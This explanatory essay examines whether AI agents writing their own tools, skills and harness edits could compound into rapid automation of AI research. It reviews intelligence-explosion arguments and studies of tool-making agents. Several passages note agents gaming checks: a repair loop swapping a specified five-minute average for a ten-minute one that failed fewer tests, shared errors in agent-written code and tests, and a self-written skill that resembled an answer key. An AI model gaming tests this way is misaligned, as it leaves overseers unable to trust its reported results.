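# Whether AI systems will soon build their own tools to speed up the automation of AI research and other work

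## What it means for an AI to make its own tools, and why this might speed up automation

AI systems now write software that they or other AI systems then use. An AI agent, a program that is built on a language model and can act on a computer, may write a script for part of a job and keep it for the next job. Agents also rewrite parts of the software that controls them, and they write faster versions of the code companies use to train new models. A much-discussed claim is that this practice will soon speed up the automation of AI research and other work, and that each round of tool-building will speed up the next.

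AI research here means all the work of making AI systems better, from routine engineering to the choice of experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts creating new tools for AI models as part of that work, along with collecting data, devising training methods and designing hardware. The report distinguishes research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to use computing time, from research engineers, who write the code for the experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. Under this division, building tools is mostly engineers' work.

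### Model, agent, harness, tool and skill

Suppose a company is training a new AI model on several thousand chips, and the training run crashes every few hours. An engineer asks an agent to find out why.

The agent is built around a model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they don't change afterwards unless someone trains the model again. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. It can write the command to open a log file (a running record of what a machine has done), but it can't run that command.

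A harness is ordinary software wrapped around a model. It gives the model instructions and a list of available tools, runs the commands the model produces, feeds back the results, keeps notes when the exchange grows too long, and stops when the job is finished or the budget has run out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness in this sense. Changing the harness can therefore make an agent better or worse even if the model stays the same.

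Many writers call a harness a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The difference matters little to the argument about self-made tools, so "harness" can cover both.

In the crash example, each machine has written its own log, and the logs total millions of lines. Passing them all through the model would be slow and expensive, so the agent writes a short program that reads every log, sorts the messages by time and prints the first error from each machine. It runs the program, finds that the same machine ran out of memory shortly before each crash, and reports this to the engineer. Then it saves the program in a folder that other agents can open.

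That program is a tool, meaning software that an agent or a person can use for a job and that can be kept after the task it was written for is done. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives two good reasons to do such work in code: having a model sort a list by generating the sorted text takes far more computation than running a sorting algorithm, and code gives the same result every time.

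However, the next agent may overlook a program in a folder or not know when to use it. One solution is a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In Anthropic's format, the agent begins a session with only the name and a short description of each skill. It reads the full instructions if the task seems to match, and opens other files only when it needs them. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, the description takes about 50 tokens (fragments of words, the units in which models read text) and the instructions about 500, so an agent can have hundreds of skills available while using relatively few tokens. For the crash, the skill might hold the log reader and a page of advice on which errors tend to be symptoms of an earlier fault. Either the engineer or the agent could write that page. In 2025, Anthropic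 already advised users to have Claude record what had worked, and hoped that agents would later create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

"AI builds its own tools" can describe several different events. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes enlarging the set of tools from calling tools, searching for the right one and coordinating several of them. In the survey's notation, an agent has a set of tools, *D*. At each step, the agent either picks a tool *d* from *D*, along with valid inputs for it, or stops and gives its answer. None of this changes *D*, but writing the log reader adds a tool to it, which the agent can pick in later steps.

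In another survey, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that leave a model's weights frozen from methods that change them by further training. Combining the two distinctions and adding the harness gives four activities to distinguish.

| Activity | In the crash example | What persists afterwards | Who decided that it should be made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a given tool | The agent runs a search command that came with the operating system | The search results; the tool itself is unchanged | Some programmer, long before; the agent only chooses when to call it |
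| Writing a new tool | The agent writes the log reader | The program, provided that the agent or someone else saves it | The agent, or the engineer who asked for it |
| Rewriting its own harness | The agent edits its control code so that every debugging job starts with the log reader | The changed harness, for every later task that runs on it | Usually people set the goal and the test, and the agent chooses the changes |
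| Training a new model | The company trains a successor, partly on records of successful debugging | New weights | The company, which has to pay for the computing |

These tools vary widely in how long they take to make and how much work they affect. A log reader takes minutes to write and helps with one kind of problem. An edit to the harness is also quick, but it affects every job, including those on which the old version did better. Training a large model can take months, but the result may be better even at tasks for which nobody has written a tool.

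The last two columns of the table matter because gains can accumulate only if something persists, and because who decided to make the tool indicates how much humans helped. An engineer who asks for a tool has already noticed that it was missing and judged that it would be worth the effort, which is sometimes the harder part of the job.

### Hard cases

Suppose first that the agent deletes the log reader as soon as it has its answer. The script served as a tool for ten minutes and may have saved a good deal of money, but it leaves nothing for a later round to build on, so it doesn't support the claim about compounding gains. *Building agents with Skills* describes a real case, in which Anthropic's staff kept seeing Claude write the same script to apply the company's styling. Keeping such a script is an obvious improvement. The benefit shrinks as models get faster and cheaper at rewriting it,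 though, and is greatest for tools that were hard to get right.

An agent that repairs the training code may also write a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. If the suite stays in the codebase, it is a tool, since every later agent and engineer can run it. It only accepts or rejects other work, so its value depends on whether it rejects the right things. Anthropic's engineers call automatic checks a natural fit for coding agents, because a program can find out whether code runs and passes its tests. They also give an example in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can also misread the task and build the same mistake into both, so that incorrect code passes.

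An engineer might tell an agent to write a faster routine for the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in a training run. If the agent succeeds and the routine goes into the training code, an AI has written a lasting tool, but the engineer decided to make it. This would be good evidence that AI systems can build useful tools, and much weaker evidence that they can do so with little human help. The routine could also matter to later agents even if no agent uses it directly, because they may run on a model that it made cheaper to train.

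The most confusing case is a coding product whose code is written mostly by the model inside it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* treats a coding agent's ability to work on its own codebase, and to write parts such as its own text renderer, as an early milestone to reach before formal evaluation makes sense. In one respect the agent is rewriting its own harness, since the changes persist and the model runs inside the changed product from then on. But if people choose the features, review the changes and decide what to release, every round of changes still goes through the company's ordinary development process. The share of code that a model wrote doesn't establish how many of the decisions it made or how much faster the company moves.

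### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the claim can be set out as an argument:

1. AI systems can build useful tools with little human help.
2. The tools make the automated work better or cheaper.
3. Gains on single tasks speed up the whole of research, or the whole of some other kind of work.
4. Faster research yields better tool-builders, so the gains feed on themselves.
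5. This happens soon, within years and not decades.

Experiments can test premises 1 and 2 fairly directly. Researchers could give the log reader to only one of two agents with the same budget, then compare how many crashes each explains.

Premise 3 is about proportions. Suppose diagnosing crashes takes a tenth of a project's time, and the log reader makes that task four times faster. The project then takes 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 of the original time, which makes it about 8% faster. Even a tool that explained every crash instantly would make the project only about 11% faster, because the other nine tenths of the work would remain.

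Premise 4 could hold by two routes. On the short route, a tool helps directly with making the next tool, as a better debugger helps whoever is writing the next debugger. On the long route, tools speed up research, research produces a better model, and the better model writes better tools. The log reader helps mainly by the long route. If the next model was due in 26 weeks and all the work went 8% faster, the model would arrive about two weeks early. Whether such gains compound depends on how much the earlier arrival adds to the next round, and on whether each round's addition holds steady or shrinks.

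### Older versions of the idea

This idea is much older than language models. The early computer scientist I. J. Good gave the strongest version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He called the expected result an intelligence explosion. Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds every human designer, so it leaves open what happens with weaker systems that are good at some parts of the work and poor at others. The present argument about tools starts from these weaker systems.

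Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) to use computers to make people more effective at intellectual work, and recommended helping computer programmers first. One of his reasons was that it is easier to test whether a program works than to test most other products of complex thought. Another, which he called the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan, was that the researchers would be building tools for a class of people that included themselves. He wanted groups of four to six people to begin by getting better at whatever programming their own research required. Later, one team would build tools for the researchers, itself included, while a second team turned the results into systems for the outside world. Each system would contain a basic tool kit and a tool-maker's tool kit for extending it. The Doug Engelbart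 Institute, which looks after his legacy, calls this his "bootstrapping strategy" and reports that he valued it above all his inventions.

Programmers had a literal example of bootstrapping by then. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run, and it is itself written in code. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp, and had it translate itself. Many later languages also have compilers written in the language they compile.

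### How the first three premises can hold while the fourth fails

A compiler that translates itself is a clear example of self-improvement that stops after one round. If it produces faster code than whatever translated it before, then translating itself makes it faster, and it can then translate everything else sooner. Programmers who spend much of their day waiting for compilers get more done. Translating itself again gains nothing, because the faster compiler still applies the same rules of translation. Developers rely on this when they test a new compiler. They commonly build it twice, using the first build to produce the second, and take any difference between the outputs as a sign of a bug.

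The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over such loops in 2008, in a series of posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that picks a set of tools that help improve one another, and keeps improving them in private until it can dominate most industries. He accepted that tools can aid each other in cycles, and that some sets of tools improve very quickly as a result. But he wrote that these bursts usually end soon, and he counted only three in human history that had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart's laboratory was the closest example of UberTool he knew of. It showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of computer professionals in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and dispersed. Its tools had not made its members radically productive,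 even at improving the tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky, who does expect an intelligence explosion from AI, agreed that Engelbart's plan could not have worked, but for a different reason. He argued that a word processor helps a writer cut and paste but doesn't help with the hard part of writing, which happens in the brain. Someone who overestimates typing's share of the work tenfold would expect a 20% gain and get 2%. He also considered a company whose first gain of 50% leads to a further 10%, and then to a further 1%. The company ends up about 67% more productive and stops improving. Three rounds of 50% would have made it more than three times as productive, with a fourth round still to come. The two cases differ in their follow-on ratio, which is the further gain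 that one unit of gain produces in the next round.

The feedback loop is also weaker when a team relies on outsiders. In Yudkowsky's example, a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from others, so a 50% improvement in its own work adds 0.5% to the total. AI companies that buy chips from other firms rely on outsiders in this way for some of what they need, but not for their software.

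Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI agents. Yudkowsky made an exception for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual labour, and agents already do some of the labour that Engelbart had to leave to people. Hanson's point about many small insights is harder to dismiss. Many agents working on real jobs might supply such insights, but agents that run on the same model will tend to share its weaknesses, unlike a varied community of users. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* names the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue for Good's thesis. These returns are roughly how much better a system gets at improving itself when it puts its gains back into self-improvement. Premise 4 concerns the same issue, and neither Engelbart's laboratory nor the compiler settles it for a tool-builder that can itself improve.

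### Two readings of today's evidence

In July 2025 CSET held a private meeting of researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants agreed that the leading companies were already using their best models to help build better ones, but disagreed about what this meant. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described, on the way to fully automated AI research. Others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets.

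In one anecdote from the workshop, an employee of an AI company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and reward. He could not have made nearly so many himself. The ambitious reading is that AI built some of the tools for training its successor, which may build better ones, while the deflationary reading is that a skilled engineer knew what he wanted and found a faster way to get it. The anecdote is consistent with both readings, and it doesn't include how much the environments improved the next model.

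Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of automation, which map fairly well onto the premises, and found that participants often talked past each other because they had different ones in mind. In the "explosion" picture, AI takes over a growing share of research, the gains compound, and premises 1 to 4 all hold. In the "fizzle" picture, AI's share also grows, but the research no longer yields enough to drive further gains, so premise 4 fails. The third picture is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Here AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programmes, which is a problem for premise 3. In the last picture, the "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may go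 very fast, but people remain central to it, and premise 1 never becomes true of the work that matters most at any given time.

Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will decide between these views, because each side has a ready explanation for evidence against it. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so fast progress on them only means that progress will stall sooner. When models do badly at something that looks simple, people who expect fast progress can blame the tools the models were given. The report's example is the difficulty that models then had in operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress could attribute it to poor software tooling and predict that performance would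 catch up as soon as the tooling improved.

That second reply is a testable claim about tools. If poor tooling is holding an agent back, an agent that can write better tooling for itself should improve without a new model or an engineer's help, and the improvement should carry over to tasks it has not seen before.

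## Tools that agents write for a task and keep for reuse

The log reader from the crash example is a good first test of the argument. Such a script is small, a program can check it, and its effect shows up in the next similar job. If agents need a lot of help to make these scripts, or gain little from them, premises 1 and 2 are unlikely to hold for more ambitious tools.

### From a repeated step to a stored tool

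The cycle starts when an agent, or the person using it, notices that a step keeps coming up. The agent writes code for the step, tests it and stores it with a description. In a later task, it finds the tool and runs it. If the tool stops working or falls out of use, the agent repairs or deletes it.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called UCT that does nearly all of this without a person. It answers mathematics and science questions, some with images. When the agent needs a tool, it first searches its existing tools. If the search fails, it files a "build ticket" that states the sub-problem and what the tool has to do. The tool is built in a separate loop to keep pages of debugging out of the original task. In that loop, the model writes the tool and a test script, runs both in a sandbox (an isolated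 environment where faulty code can do no damage), and gives the code and results to another model for review. A tool enters the library only if it passes both the tests and the review. The library stores the code, instructions for calling it, a list of required software, and the test results.

Later, when no task is waiting, a maintenance routine goes through the usage logs, merges tools that do the same job, and discards tools that agents rarely call or that often fail. Shen and colleagues report gains of about 21% and 23% on benchmarks of mathematical and scientific reasoning.

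UCT skips the first stage of the cycle, which is waiting to see whether a step recurs. It builds a tool the first time one is missing and sorts out which tools were worth having during the later clean-up. This makes sense only if building a tool takes very few resources.

### When a tool pays for itself

A tool is worth building if

number of uses × saving per use > cost of building.

Suppose a tool saves five minutes per use and takes an engineer ten hours to write. It breaks even after 120 uses. If an agent writes it and the engineer spends only 20 minutes explaining the job and checking the result, it breaks even after 4 uses, ignoring the cost of the tokens.

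The lower threshold matters most for chores that come up too rarely to justify an engineer's time. Suppose an office has fifty different five-minute chores, and each comes up twenty times a year. If each tool takes ten hours to write, that is 500 minutes more than it saves in its first year, so nobody writes any of them. If each takes 20 minutes, it saves a net 80 minutes that year, and all fifty together save about 67 hours. The change matters less for tools with thousands of uses, because engineers were already writing those.

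This simple rule leaves out failures. Suppose the tool gives a wrong answer once in fifty uses, and each wrong answer takes four hours to fix. Those fixes take an average of 4.8 minutes per use, which reduces the saving to 0.2 minutes and raises the break-even point of the quickly written tool from 4 uses to 100. Once an agent can write a tool in a few minutes, the tool's reliability can matter much more than the time spent writing it. Time spent finding the right tool also reduces the saving.

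### Two systems from 2023

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, built their method (LATM) around this calculation. GPT-4 made the tools, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used them. GPT-4 wrote a general Python function for each type of problem from three worked examples, then wrote tests from three more. It packaged the function with examples of how to turn a question in words into a function call, so the cheaper model only had to translate each new question into a call.

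On 240 test questions about finding a meeting time that suits everyone, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 18.9% right without the tool and 100% with it. GPT-4 got 55.6% right without the tool. The gain was smaller on puzzles about putting five objects in order, where the tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 66.4% to 79.7%, still below the 88.8% that GPT-4 scored without it. If building a tool takes ten GPT-4 calls and GPT-4 costs exactly 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, building the tool and using it with GPT-3.5 Turbo becomes cheaper than sending every question to GPT-4 by the eleventh question.

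Making tools for three of the six problem types required the stronger model. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five attempts on each of these types, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen, while GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five attempts. Error messages from the tests led GPT-4 to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. The researchers chose the six problem types, all of which have short, well-known solutions, and supplied the examples.

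In the same month, *Voyager* (2023) presented an agent that chose for itself which tools to make. It plays the video game Minecraft, where a player gathers materials and crafts them into better equipment. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension, a "curriculum" agent picks the next task based on the surroundings and the player's inventory. An "action" agent writes JavaScript code to carry it out, and a "critic" agent checks whether the attempt worked. If it did, the code goes into a skill library, where later programs can call it. If it didn't, the action agent tries again with the critic's comments. Voyager could take its library into a new Minecraft world and solve new tasks there from scratch, while rival methods struggled.

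Voyager is an early case of an agent that notices a need, builds a tool to meet it and reuses that tool in a new setting. This was much easier in Minecraft than it would be in an office. Checking for success takes little time or computation, because a player either has an iron sword or doesn't, and old tools keep working because the rules stay the same.

### Writing tools in the middle of a software task

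By late 2025, the best models could decide in the middle of a real programming job that a tool was worth writing. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a harness of about 100 lines that could only run terminal commands. They added instructions for writing tools as scripts, and a short message after every step asking the model whether making or changing a tool would help. They tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

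Some of the tools were improved versions of ordinary ones. A common terminal command for replacing text gives no warning if the text isn't there, so an agent can wrongly believe it has changed a file. The agent wrote an editor that reports the failure. Other tools were made for a single problem. In a project for cataloguing books, the agent wrote a program that displays records in a specialised library format, including binary files that it couldn't otherwise read. It couldn't have known at the start of the task that it would need this program.

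On a random sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without writing tools, 64% with the instructions alone, and 76% with the repeated question as well. The last two figures differ by only six problems. On all 500, the model's score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Three other models gained a little over 3 points each. These smaller gains are probably better estimates of the benefit than the 14 points on the small sample. Xia and colleagues didn't test an agent that reflects without making tools, so some of the gain may come from reflecting after each step.

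As with LATM, weak models made poor toolmakers. The score of GPT-5-Nano, a small model, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 problems because it often got stuck in a loop and didn't understand what the tools were for. If this pattern holds, premise 1 should become truer as models improve. Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, though Xia and colleagues suggest saving them as skills in future work. Their results therefore support writing tools for the job at hand, but don't show whether a growing library would help.

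### Amazon's warehouse alarms

The most detailed evidence about a tool library in daily use comes from Amazon. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms on the outbound dock of a fulfilment centre, where machines sort packages before they leave. The agent has to be fast because a fault can spread across the dock within minutes, and it has to be right because remedies such as shutting down equipment or moving staff are expensive. It follows a written decision tree with 44 questions (for example, whether a robot's error rate is above a threshold) and 19 possible actions.

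In the original design, a main agent passed each question to a helper agent, which wrote new code to query the warehouse's data. Each alarm involves three to ten questions, and the helper could need more than 100 turns for the most complex alarms. Most of this effort was spent repeatedly translating the same sentences of the procedure into the same queries. Amazon's team had a model do the translation once for each question, in advance, and keep the result as a tool.

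To build a tool, an agent first works through the question on three past cases, which leaves a record of working code, the real format of the data, and whether each answer was right. A tool-making model then reads the procedure and this record and writes a candidate tool. Finally, the system runs the candidate on up to 200 past cases with known answers. If the candidate gets any wrong, a model writes a short diagnosis and the tool-making model tries again, for at most three rounds.

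Kujanpää and colleagues count a tool as passing only if it gives the right verdict on every case in a separate set. Working from the written procedure alone, the model wrote passing tools for 75.7% of the questions. That share rose to 84.9% with the record added, 89.3% with the repair rounds added instead, and 94.5% with both. The library that went into service came from a single run of the process, and 42 of its 44 tools passed.

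The agent's median time to finish an alarm fell by 42% in production when the helper called tools instead of writing code. The tools' answers are short enough for the main agent to read directly, which makes the helper unnecessary. In a controlled experiment, removing the helper cut the median time by a further 62%. On 1,500 historical alarms, the tools reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. Without the tools, the helper sometimes used a similar but wrong metric, or reached the right conclusion and reported it incorrectly.

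Building the library took about 800,000 tokens, and the tools reduced the agent's output from 14,998 tokens per alarm to 6,225. After about 91 alarms, the library had saved as many tokens as it took to build, and the agent has since used it on more than 5,000. The comparison is rough because it leaves out all the human work and because a stronger, presumably more expensive model built the tools.

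The tools also made upkeep easier. Because a tool's output is repeatable, a change in its results points to a change in the data. For instance, an agent that reviews the logs noticed that one data source had switched from percentages to decimals (75 became 0.75). To fix such a problem, the team reruns the build process and reviews the new version before releasing it.

People still did a lot of the work. The written procedure already divided the job into 44 questions, so the agents didn't have to notice which steps recurred. Experts specified how to work out the right answer to each question, and the team turned their guidance into a program that labelled about 16,000 cases. Each new version of the agent ran alongside the old one on live alarms while people investigated disagreements between the two. People also decided which tools went into service.

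With only five labelled cases per question, the system still reached 91.8%, and a variant that used none, relying on votes among candidate tools and checks by other models, reached 91.6%. The written procedure is harder to do without, because tests can't settle what an ambiguous sentence was meant to say. Four questions accounted for almost all the remaining failures, because the text was ambiguous or the cases didn't cover some rare situation. Clarifying the text and adding cases raised the pass rate to 99.9%. In one of the four, the procedure called for a five-minute average. The first version of the tool had this almost right, but the repair process replaced it with a ten-minute average that failed fewer tests.

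All of these gains are relative to an agent that writes its code afresh each time, and an engineer could have written the tools by hand. The labelling program already contained the experts' logic, though in a form that couldn't run on live data. Kujanpää and colleagues expect their method's advantage over handwritten tools to be mostly in maintenance. The case is strong evidence for premise 2 but only partial evidence for premise 1, because the models wrote, tested and repaired the tools, while people decided what to build and what counted as correct.

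### Skills that models write for themselves

A program can compare the verdicts from Amazon's tools with known answers, but a skill is often a page of advice, which is harder to check. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. A program marks every result. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%.

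For three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the model wrote for itself. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote a skill, under instructions not to solve the task. The agent then attempted the task in a fresh session, with only that skill to help it.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
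| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on the first version of the benchmark, but the tasks and agents have changed since then.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), a newer test in investment management, supports the same conclusion. It gives an agent 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the original task. Self-written skills usually failed to help. The break-even rule suggests that this is a harsh test, because a single use has to make up for all the work of writing the skill. *FinSkillBench* notes that such skills might still be useful if agents kept, tested and corrected them over time.

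In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance built an agent that writes skills as it works and keeps notes on how each one performs. If a skill comes with code and tests, the agent can't store it until the tests pass. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent solved 46.95% without skills, 53.42% with skills it had written, and 59.67% with human-written ones, so its own skills provided about half the benefit of the human ones. They also helped a different agent, Hermes, which scored 51.90% with them and 48.02% with the human-written skills. On a separate benchmark, the human-written skills did much better, at 72.0% against 48.0% for the agent-written ones.

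SkillsBench has replaced some tasks and edited others between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out. Comparisons within each paper still hold, but they conflict on whether self-written skills help or hurt. A small experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) suggests why both results are possible. GPT-5.5 wrote a useful and a harmful version of each skill, and another model attempted 30 tasks that involved operating simulated apps. The second model succeeded in 23% of attempts without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the harmful ones. Models can evidently write very helpful skills, and the difficulty is making sure that an agent stores and then uses the good ones.

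### Why stored skills fail

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the skill it had written. An unopened skill can hardly lower a score, so something else in the experiment probably explains part of those two agents' 11-point losses. With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct solution while preparing the skill but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

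Finding the right skill gets harder as the library grows. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected about 34,000 public skills and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| The right skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, free to load them or not | 51.2% |
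| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search over all 34,000, with the right ones included | 40.1% |
| The same search, with the right ones removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Two other models did slightly worse with the last kind of search than with no skills. Liu and colleagues also argue that SkillsBench overstates the benefit of human-written skills. For example, in a task about counting days of flooding, the three skills supplied the data source, where to find the flood thresholds and code for the counting, which together came close to a full solution. Li and colleagues did screen their skills for leaked answers, but skills with only general advice would probably have helped less.

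A related problem is that tool descriptions crowd a model's context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) expanded a library from 30 to 240 tools and gave all the descriptions to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its accuracy fell to 34.5%, although the tasks required no new tools. When they gave the model only a short list of tools for each type of task, its accuracy stayed at 53.8% or above.

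The short lists come from the agent's own past work. For each earlier request, the method keeps the model's answer *y* fixed and removes the output of one tool *s* from the record *h*. The tool's score is

*I*(*s*) = *L*(*y* | *h*) − *L*(*y* | *h* without *s*),

where *L* is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. A high score means that the answer depended on the tool. The method averages the scores over many requests of the same type and keeps the tools with the highest averages. It doesn't need to know whether the answers were right, so it measures what the model relied on, which isn't always what it should have relied on.

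Both problems get worse when tools are easy to make. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, up from some 37,000 in a snapshot from January 2026, and rated their average quality at 6.2 out of 12. Each tool added to a library also makes the others a little harder to find, which the break-even rule leaves out because it treats each tool separately. An office that builds all fifty of its small tools needs a way to choose among them, and that will take up part of the 67 hours.

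Even a skill that the agent finds and reads may be wrong. In a task about a 3D scan, one self-written skill included a warning that the measurements were in millimetres. Both runs that used the skill relied on the warning and gave a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed the marking to accept the millimetre reading too, so the instructions may have been unclear. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the model had seen the items that the marking program would check. It listed them in the skill, which made the skill closer to an answer key than to reusable advice.

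Sound advice can also do harm when agents misapply it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found failures where agents followed a skill too rigidly or used one on a problem that called for a different approach. Skills written by humans lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, in some cases by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained less than one point.

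These faults look at least partly fixable. Amazon's and ByteDance's systems both test code before storing it. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try out the skills it found and adapt them to the task before starting, which recovered much of the lost performance when the skills were reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of work in a computer terminal, finding and adapting skills this way raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

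### People who don't write code

The break-even calculation changes most for people who couldn't have written the tool at all. A lawyer who wanted a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts used to have to find a programmer or do without. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a lawyer building such a script as an example of the sessions it covers. The study analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model inferred from the transcripts whether each session succeeded and, where there were enough clues, the user's occupation.

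On the study's strict measure, a session counts as a success only with hard evidence, such as passing tests or a user confirming that the job is done. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met this standard 34% of the time, and everyone else met it 29% of the time. On a looser measure that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group on the strict measure.

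Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. Sessions by users who seemed new to the task met the strict standard 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert here if she can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the month-end case it gets wrong. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, a division of labour similar to the one at Amazon.

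People choose their own tasks, which weakens the comparison between occupations. A lawyer's script may well be easier to write than a software engineer's, so similar success rates don't mean that the two could do each other's work. The study is still good evidence that people without a programming background can now get working software made. But not every session that produces code produces a tool, and Anthropic can't tell from a transcript whether anyone ran the code again after the session ended. It therefore can't tell whether the lawyer's script ever reached a fifth use, when a tool like the one in the 20-minute example starts to save time.

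## Agents that rewrite the software around themselves

When an agent edits its harness instead of writing a separate tool, the change affects all its later work. Such edits are also closer to what premise 4 describes, because an agent with a better harness may be better at making the next change.

### The search loop

Suppose the company from the crash example has records of 50 past crashes with known causes, and its debugging agent can explain 30 of them. To improve the agent without an engineer, the company could run this loop:

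1. The agent works on all 50 crashes, and the system saves a full record of each attempt, including commands, outputs and errors.
2. A model reads the records of the 20 failures and looks for faults that recur. In eight of them, say, the agent answered after reading the log from only one machine.
3. The model proposes a change to the harness code, such as a check that rejects any answer until the agent has opened the other logs.
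4. The changed agent works on the crashes again, and a program counts how many it explains.
5. If the count goes up, the new harness replaces the old one. Some systems also keep other versions in an archive, because a version with a low score may still lead to a good one later.
6. The loop starts again from the new version, or from one in the archive, until the budget runs out.

The second step is difficult because many failures have nothing to do with the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a practical way to identify the ones that do. The harness is at fault if a run fails because an editing tool rejected the change or the agent stopped before testing it, even though the model's reasoning identified the right fix or the agent succeeded on a retry. If the tools work on every retry and the agent still gets the logic wrong, the problem is the model,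 and the search should not change the harness.

The model's weights normally stay fixed, as do the tasks and the scoring. A harness search can therefore bring out abilities the model already has, but anything the agent learns has to be stored in code and notes. The research assistant in Yang's *ScienceBuddy* (2026) is an exception. It improves the harness with the model fixed, then trains the model under the improved harness. A fixed scoring program can also halt the search. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how progress slows once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, and presents a method that changes the test along with the agent. Checking, in step 4, is usually the most expensive part, and took 75% to 94% of the cost in a study cited by 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026).

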